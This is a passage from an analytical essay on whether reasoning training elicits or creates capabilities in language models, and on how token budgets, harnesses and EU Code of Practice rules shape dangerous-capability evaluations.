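The 76% recovery is harder to interpret because the models received different prompts. In the ICML version, the base model receives only the question, with and without steering, while the trained models are also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues left out this instruction so that the prompt would not be the source of any reasoning by the steered model. But part of the gap between the base and trained models may then be due to the missing instruction, and steering may partly substitute for it. In the largest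 RL pair, steering mostly triggers ordinary working steps. On MATH-500, "performing calculations" accounts for 37% of the steered positions. Giving the unsteered base model the same instruction would show how much of the recovery depends on it.

### Why distillation may differ from RL

The pattern that Venhoff and colleagues found makes sense. RL can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces itself, whereas distillation trains it on a stronger model's solutions, which may contain steps and methods that the base model would hardly ever write. A few steering vectors might therefore be enough to reproduce the effect of RL but not that of distillation.

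The low figure for distilled models could also reflect a failure of steering. The researchers trained the vectors on solutions of at most 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write far longer ones. The categories may also have been poor. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, 82% of the steered positions on MATH-500 belonged to "problem restatement" and 17% to "metacognitive markers". Repeatedly pushing a base model to restate the question reveals little about what else it can do. A failed intervention is weaker evidence about the base model than a successful one, because a better intervention might have worked.

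The 11% result also doesn't show what happens when the training set is small. DeepSeek distilled these models on about 800,000 examples, nearly a thousand times as many as LIMO's 817. Training on that scale could teach a good deal of new mathematics as well as a way of working through problems. No steering result here covers a model distilled on 817 examples, so it is unknown whether steering could imitate one as easily as it imitates a model trained by RL. The 11% is therefore not a reason to reject Ye and colleagues' view that training on a small set mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

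### Other ways to nudge a base model

In *Logit Arithmetic*, the guidance comes from a pair of small models, one before and one after reasoning training. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. At each step the method takes the large model's logits and adds the difference between the two small models' logits. Because logits work like logarithms, this multiplies probabilities:

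new probability ∝ p_large × (p_small, trained / p_small, untrained).

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "So" and "Wait". The large model gives "Wait" a probability of 5%, and training has raised the small model's probability of "Wait" from 2% to 20%. Multiplying the large model's probability of each token by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before training gives weights of 0.05 × (0.20/0.02) = 0.5 for "Wait" and 0.95 × (0.80/0.98) ≈ 0.78 for "So". After the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the large model writes "Wait" 39% of the time.

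Guiding Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 32.7% to 41.2%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 58.6%, so the guidance closed about a third of the gap. On AIME 2025, the average response grew to 5,977 tokens and the score rose from 8.3% to 19.2%. But the small guide scored 18.8% by itself, so the large model may have added almost nothing on this exam. The results on the harder MATH problems are better evidence for elicitation, because the guide alone scored 47.7% and the large model alone 50.8%, but together they reached 60.7%.

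Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues also used a guide trained by RL on only two questions. It raised the large model's average to 36.8% and its score on the harder MATH problems to 61.1%, slightly above the result with the distilled guide. The guide can't have learned much mathematics from two questions, so this result fits elicitation well, though the score on AIME 2025 rose only from 8.3% to 11.2%.

A lighter intervention needs no second model during generation. In *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a base model's activations on long, reflective, correct solutions with its activations on short, unreflective, wrong ones. They selected 150 activations that differed strongly between the two sets. After each sentence the model wrote with at least five digits, they inserted "wait" and amplified those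 activations by an amount that faded over the following tokens.

When Zhao and colleagues combined the amplification with inserting "wait", Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 69.2% to 72.0% on MATH-500 and from 45.0% to 57.5% on the 2023 AMC problems. Inserting "wait" without the amplification lowered the scores to 66.0% and 40.0%, so the word's effect depended on the model's internal state when it processed the word. The intervention made the model more inclined to check its work, as the share of MATH-500 answers containing a reflective phrase rose from 10% to 49%. But it didn't make the model reason at length, since those answers grew only from 328 tokens to 369.

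ReasonCACHE, a method from February 2026, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a stored prefix, a set of internal vectors that the model uses as though they came from text before the question. The prefix is the same for every question, so it can contain general methods, as a long prompt could, but not hints about a particular question. It can also be large. In a 60-layer model with a width of 5,000, a prefix of 100 positions with two vectors per layer holds 100 × 60 × 2 × 5,000 = 60 million adjustable numbers. That is six times as many as in the smallest LoRA experiment described earlier, which did change the weights. A method that leaves the weights unchanged may therefore still add a lot to the model.

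### What comes in with the nudge

A base model that succeeds after a small intervention could, in one sense, already do nearly all of what the task requires. When Zhang and colleagues borrowed 4% of the tokens, the base model generated the other 96%, including most of the overlap check in the problem about pairs. Its weights could carry out that check once the preceding text prompted it.

But a small share of the tokens can carry a lot of information. If the base model gives a borrowed token a probability of one in four, that token supplies two bits, and 250 of them supply 500. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only ten bits to specify. We therefore can't rule out, by counting tokens, that the trained model supplied the crucial part of a solution. Sometimes it evidently supplied content. In the 38 successful responses examined, 202 replacements changed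 a number, or about five per response. In one geometry problem, the base model would have given a length as 0, and the trained model's token changed it to 6.

Venhoff and colleagues anticipate a form of this objection, arguing that 15 vectors hold too little information to push a model towards the right words in hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors alone, but a model that has read the problem helps choose among them repeatedly. Each choice among 15 options can carry up to 3.9 bits, so 60 steered tokens could carry over 200 bits. The vectors were also trained on 9,794 solved questions, about half of them from the training portion of MATH. These included none of the test problems, but if 817 examples can teach a procedure, so can 9,794. With 15 categories and a width of 5,000, the vectors contain 75,000 numbers, and the network that sets their strength contains about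 2.6 million. Together, these are about a quarter as many trained values as in the smallest LoRA experiment, and most people would call that experiment training.

Interventions that are the same for every problem are less open to this objection. "Alright" recovered about a third of the RL gain on AIME, and the general vector recovered 58% of QwQ's advantage on MATH-500. The result for "Alright" is easier to interpret because anyone could have typed the word, whereas the vector came from training on a reasoning model's solutions and might encode some general method. The remaining gains depend on the state of the solution, and only interventions that had a trained model's help have recovered much of them.

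That part is often described as knowing when to check, backtrack or try another method. One could say that this is only a matter of using existing skills, since a base model that can check for overlap already has the skill of checking and RL has only taught it when to use it. Athletes and musicians also improve their timing without learning new movements.

On hard problems, though, choosing the next step is a large part of the difficulty. A student may know every technique in the textbook and still fail the exam because she doesn't see which one a question needs. Her teacher could help her pass by saying "check for double counting" at the right moment, but that wouldn't show that she could have solved the problem alone. The failure of the fixed rules is further evidence of this. To insert "Wait" usefully, a model has to distinguish a total that needs checking from one that doesn't, which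 takes some understanding of the solution so far and is therefore a capability in the ordinary sense of the word.

RL may not have created the ability to make the right choices. Given 256 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. The base model must therefore make the right choices occasionally, unless it reached many of those answers by luck. That is possible, because 256 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include a given answer 23% of the time. With borrowed tokens, the share of problems solved at least once was 67.5%, but the confidence interval for the difference from the base model includes zero, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created new reasoning paths.

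Most plausibly, the base model had the individual steps and some unreliable ability to choose among them, and RL made the choosing much more reliable. This is elicitation if an unreliable ability counts as a capability, but if the test is whether the model could solve the problem in a normal attempt, RL added something that the interventions had to take from the trained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest an experiment that would narrow the disagreement by taking only the reflective words from the trained model, at the positions it chooses, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often. If most of the later gain remained, the trained model would be contributing mainly its timing. If the gain disappeared, it would have come from the trained model's ordinary words and numbers, and it would be harder to maintain that RL had taught the model only when to use what it knew.

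## What the choice of budget changes in capability assessment

Evaluators of a commercial model can seldom compare it with its base model. They still have to decide how much computation the model may use, and the capability they report depends on that decision. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates this because it gives the cost of each success. Epoch tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

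A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch also gave the same version further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the software it worked with. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
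| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the standard limit would have excluded them all. A limit of $700 would have admitted at least one solution to each. But the table leaves out the cost of the failures, which brought the total to over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

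Astra's weights were the same throughout, so training can't explain the difference between two problems and five. The budget may not explain all of it either, because Epoch also varied the software and the number of attempts. Epoch therefore keeps 3% as Astra's score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. That count includes solutions obtained on any budget, so it isn't comparable with the 3%.

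### One model with two kinds of software

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from the same month, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it shortens the record when it grows too long (compaction). The test that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

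OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the likely reason two months earlier, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, but ARC Prize itself ran Astra under both setups and found a larger difference.

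Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so both are much like giving a person more scratch paper. It therefore seems reasonable to say that Astra could already play these games and that the Standard harness hindered it. ARC Prize still has a good reason to report the lower score, because the Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Solving them that way requires a somewhat different ability, which includes knowing what to write down.

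Evaluators can't substitute the reasoning setting for a budget here. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at reasoning effort "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". The run at "max" cost about half as much as the run at "none", presumably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves, and each move costs money. With the Provider Adapter, even the run at "none" scored 96.7%. So two evaluators could set the same effort level and still differ widely in the computation they allowed and the score they reported.

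### Larger budgets in official tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the effect of budgets more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). It ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same software. It raised the token limits well above the usual ones, replaced old context with summaries, and let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, it told the model whether each answer was correct.

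| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
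| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. This explanation does not apply to HealthBench, where scores hardly moved even though the limit rose more than six-hundredfold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and least where feedback is weak or absent.

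Two features of the method probably make the gains look larger than an ordinary user would see. First, McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as a success if any of its submissions is correct, much as pass@k does. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Second, feedback can raise the gain, which on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the model learned whether it was right and 8.3 when it didn't. Feedback is realistic in tests of hacking, because an intruder soon finds out whether an exploit works, but someone asking a scholarly question usually gets no such signal. The FrontierMath figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 12 problems.

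The clearest effects are in cybersecurity. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. No model with less than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a longer exercise that simulates an attack on a network and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI also estimated time horizons like METR's, but for an 80% chance of success. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

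A low token limit would shorten the horizon because, in both AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A fixed limit therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine the horizon. AISI's data scatter a good deal around this trend, and AISI has tested it in only these two fields.

### What the European Code asks of evaluators

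The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", such as adapting test-time compute, changing the software and tools around the model, and fine-tuning. At a minimum, evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and match the model's expected use.

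Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluation teams must have "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs". Neither appendix gives a number of tokens, a sum of money or a rule for deciding when a run is long enough. A provider that stopped at 2.5 million tokens and one that stopped at 50 million could both claim that their budgets were adequate, though AISI's results suggest they might report very different capabilities.

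The Code's glossary defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities", done so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". This is broader than the term's meaning in the scientific dispute. Under the Code, fine-tuning a model on long solutions before testing it counts as elicitation, whether the examples draw out an existing capability or teach a new one. That is sensible for a risk assessment, because someone who means harm could use the capability in either case.

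The Code also covers changes to the budget after release. A provider must update its report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities have changed or will change materially. The Code's examples of causes include further training, additional tools and an "increase in inference compute". So a company that raises the reasoning limit on an existing model without changing its weights may have to assess the model again.

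Test budgets vary in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Appendix 3.2. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and best-of-five results in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. Five attempts add only parallel work, so flexible token limits are likely to be more informative for tasks with many dependent steps.

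### Releasing weights that others can retrain

Suppose the invented scores from the first section came from a test of a dangerous skill. A developer deciding whether to publish the base model's weights tests the model with 500 tokens and finds 20%. A more careful developer allows 16,000 tokens and finds 35%. Both results are correct, but neither shows the 70% that anyone who downloads the weights could reach by training the model further.

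This further training can take little compute. In the s1 experiment, it took 26 minutes on 16 processors for mathematics. A matched budget is therefore necessary for this decision but not sufficient. The developer also has to train a copy of the model to reason at length, then test that copy with a long budget. The Code's wording supports this, since it lists fine-tuning as an elicitation technique and requires safeguards that can withstand it, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A company that serves a model only through its own website can lower the token limit when a problem appears, but it can't do so for people who already have the weights.

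Even a trained copy may not show the worst case. The s1 model improved a week later when its makers took their training examples from a better teacher model, and people who download weights can later use teachers that don't exist yet. The Code requires a safety margin for such changes, including "capability improvements after the time of assessment", but lets the provider decide how large the margin is.

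Whether training elicits a capability or creates one affects which safeguards are likely to work. If dangerous knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, then removing it from the pretraining data should keep the trained copy's score low. There is some reason to expect this, because Qwen1.5 learned little mathematics from the same 817 examples that greatly improved its successor. If a few thousand examples can supply the missing knowledge, filtering the pretraining data will protect much less. Most of the evidence concerns mathematics, so a developer would have to test this on the skill in question.

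### Comparing two models

When OpenAI released Astra, many reports, including coverage by the technology news site TNW, compared its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two models were tested differently, Astra with the Provider Adapter and Sol with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% but smaller than the first comparison suggested.

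Comparing two models with the same harness and token budget is fair in one sense, but the result may hold only at that budget. AISI found that newer models kept gaining at high budgets, while older ones gained less. One recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A low budget can therefore hide part of what each model can do and part of the difference between generations.

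To find where the newer models' advantage came from, McFadyen and colleagues separately measured the share of tasks a model could solve in at least two attempts, how reliably it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. A larger budget mostly didn't let the older models catch up, as it would have if the newer ones had merely become quicker. This suggests a real difference in what the models can do with a long budget. As with the tests of immediate answers, though, a comparison of successive commercial models can't show what reasoning training contributed.

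The choice of budget could have legal consequences under the Code. A provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer", and so avoid independent external evaluation for the risk in question, if the model meets several conditions. One is that it scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks than an earlier model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. The passage specifies no budget for the comparison, though it refers back to the general requirements on evaluation. A newer model might match the older one at a small budget but score much higher at a larger one. An evaluator who wants the exemption to be safe should therefore compare the two at the largest budget that matters for the risk.

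Evaluators must also decide what to hold equal across models, such as dollars or tokens. Epoch sets its limit in dollars at each company's standard prices, which suits a buyer who wants to know what $300 will achieve. But a price cut can then raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Astra's solution to problem 548 cost $363. If its token price fell by 20%, the same solution would cost $290 and come within the limit. A token limit avoids this, but it counts a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a large, expensive model.

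### Regulating by training compute

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines says that people who modify someone else's model become providers of a new model "only in exceptional circumstances", when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, they need to document only the modification.

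Training costs about 6N operations per token, three times as much as a forward pass. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is 6.4 × 10²³. Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on 1,000 long solutions of 5,000 tokens each and repeats them ten times. The model processes 50 million tokens, which takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly one part in 67,000 of the threshold. With 800,000 solutions of the same length, the number DeepSeek used for its distilled models, and two passes through them, the training would still reach only about a four-hundredth of the threshold. (Neither figure includes the cost of writing the solutions.) In this example, the original model also stays well below 10²⁵ operations, before and after the training.

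According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the underlying test is whether a modification leads to a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The blog says that the Commission will assess this case by case, using the one-third threshold as a general presumption, and that few current modifications are expected to reach it. For someone who doesn't know the original compute, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives one third of 10²⁵ operations as the substitute threshold for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others.

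A regulator who wanted to measure the change in capability directly would have to choose a budget. In the invented example, the modification would seem minor at the short budget, where the gain is 5 points, but not at the long budget, where it is 35. If the original model had scored nearly as well as the trained one at the long budget, most of the risk would already have been present in the model its first provider released. The matched comparison therefore helps decide who should have noticed the risk, while the modified model's score at a long budget shows how large the risk is.

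Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says any later development by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model, so the one-third rule doesn't apply when that provider does the training. A provider that follows the Code must still update its risk report if the training materially changes the model's capabilities. An outsider who gives the same weights the same training will usually have none of a provider's duties.

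The Commission's one way to close the gap is to designate a model as having systemic risk even below 10²⁵ operations, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This would cover a modest model that a little training had made much stronger, but only after someone had tested it with a long enough budget to notice. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the Act differently.

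### Fixed limits, matched budgets and curves

A fixed limit makes results comparable over time and between laboratories. For this reason, AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task in its earlier estimates of time horizons, though it acknowledged that this is "relatively low". A fixed limit also gives some information about cost. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announcements of mathematical discoveries by AI often omit the number of attempts and the computation used, so nobody can tell how often such efforts fail or what a success costs. A low limit also helps in assessing misuse by people with little money, since far more of them can afford a skill that appears at $5 of computation than one that appears at $5,000.

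The case for matched budgets is that users can buy more tokens than the evaluator allowed. AISI notes that as prices fall, capabilities that were once too expensive become affordable. A finished model has no further-trained version to match, so the right budget is whatever a later user would plausibly spend, which is hard to know.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance as a curve over a wide range of budgets. This needn't take more computation than a single test at the highest budget. They record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so one set of long attempts also gives the success rate at every lower budget. The method assumes that a model with a small budget would begin in the same way as one with a large budget. That may not hold if the model can check how much of its budget is left, as Epoch's agent could. A few direct tests at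 lower budgets would show whether the curve is accurate there.

Even with a curve of scores across budgets, someone who must approve or refuse a release needs to know which point matters, and two evaluators can agree on the whole curve but choose different points. The curve does let a reader who expects a different budget find the relevant score without repeating the test.

It is fair to object that a budget meant to reflect what users might buy has no natural ceiling. If an evaluator can always spend more, no failure is final, and with enough attempts even a model that picks tokens at random will succeed. AISI's answer is to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a curve as

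g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when g is below 1. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61% at 10 million has a slope of 1/0.301, or about 3.3, so its curve is still rising.

The rule is useful but unreliable on small problem sets. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the score must rise by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling to count as flat. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts under each kind of feedback, so a single success during that doubling adds 1.7 points and raises the slope to 5.5. A plateau may also come from the testing method rather than the model, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Some curves haven't flattened. AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated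 attacks. In later tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version leveled off on The Last Ones at a high but not perfect score.

If a curve never levels off, the evaluator can cap the budget at what an attacker could spend. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a non-state attacker as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code doesn't set that sum as a budget for testing capabilities, but evaluators could use it as one. It would pay for more than 3,000 attempts at Epoch's limit of $300 each. For ordinary work, a human expert's fee is another possible ceiling, since few people will pay more to use a model than an expert would charge. That ceiling is less reliable for serious crimes, because the expert may refuse at any price.

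Any such ceiling will need revising as prices fall and methods improve, which is a reason to date it and explain the choice. The objection is strong against claims that a model can't do something on any budget, but much weaker against a claim that it fails on a budget of €1 million in October 2026.

### Reporting runs that stop early

A score at a fixed limit mixes answers the model had finished with answers the evaluator forced out of it. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, propose separating four results:

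- how often the model finishes with a correct answer before the limit;
- how often it is right if the evaluator stops it there and takes its best answer so far;
- how two models or settings compare on the questions where neither has finished;
- how much probability the model gives to the correct answer.

Researchers can find a model's best answer to a multiple-choice question partway through its reasoning by closing the reasoning trace and reading the probability the model gives each option. On one set of questions with up to ten options, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time without reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, which was almost the same as when it reasoned without being cut off. Replacing the trace with one from another question lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points, so reasoning about the question itself produced much of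 the benefit.

One of their experiments shows why a single score isn't enough. They asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early, then stopped it at 512 tokens. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of questions it finished and answered correctly rose much more, from 18.2% to 31.9%. By subtraction, correct answers from unfinished traces fell from 41.5% of all questions to 31.6%. Most of the change was therefore in when the model finished. But among pairs of runs in which neither finished, the instruction still gave an advantage of 2.7 points, so the early reasoning had also improved a little. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was down to 1.0 point and might have been chance.

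Telling the model its exact limit, rather than a different number, made no clear difference to accuracy, which changed by 0.2 points or less on average. This somewhat reassures evaluators who read low-budget scores from a single set of long runs, although the result comes from one fairly small model.

Carlon and colleagues found a larger effect in gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. When they stopped high-effort runs at the length where low- or medium-effort runs had finished, the lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a limit of 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from finishing sooner, and the differences among runs still unfinished were smaller and mixed. High effort could reach higher final accuracy if allowed to finish. An evaluator with a tight limit would thus have ranked the settings in the opposite order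 from one with a generous limit.

In the last of the four results, when the model stopped early and was wrong, it often gave most of the probability to its wrong answer. A setting that raises accuracy at a deadline can therefore still make errors harder to spot for anyone who relies on the model's confidence.

Carlon and colleagues varied prompts and effort settings and did not compare models before and after reasoning training. Evaluators could still use their method to tell whether a reasoning-trained model that was cut short had merely not finished or was heading for a wrong answer. The method works best when the model has options to choose from. For a half-written proof or an unfinished attack on a network, evaluators would need another measure of progress, such as AISI's count of completed steps, out of 32, in The Last Ones.
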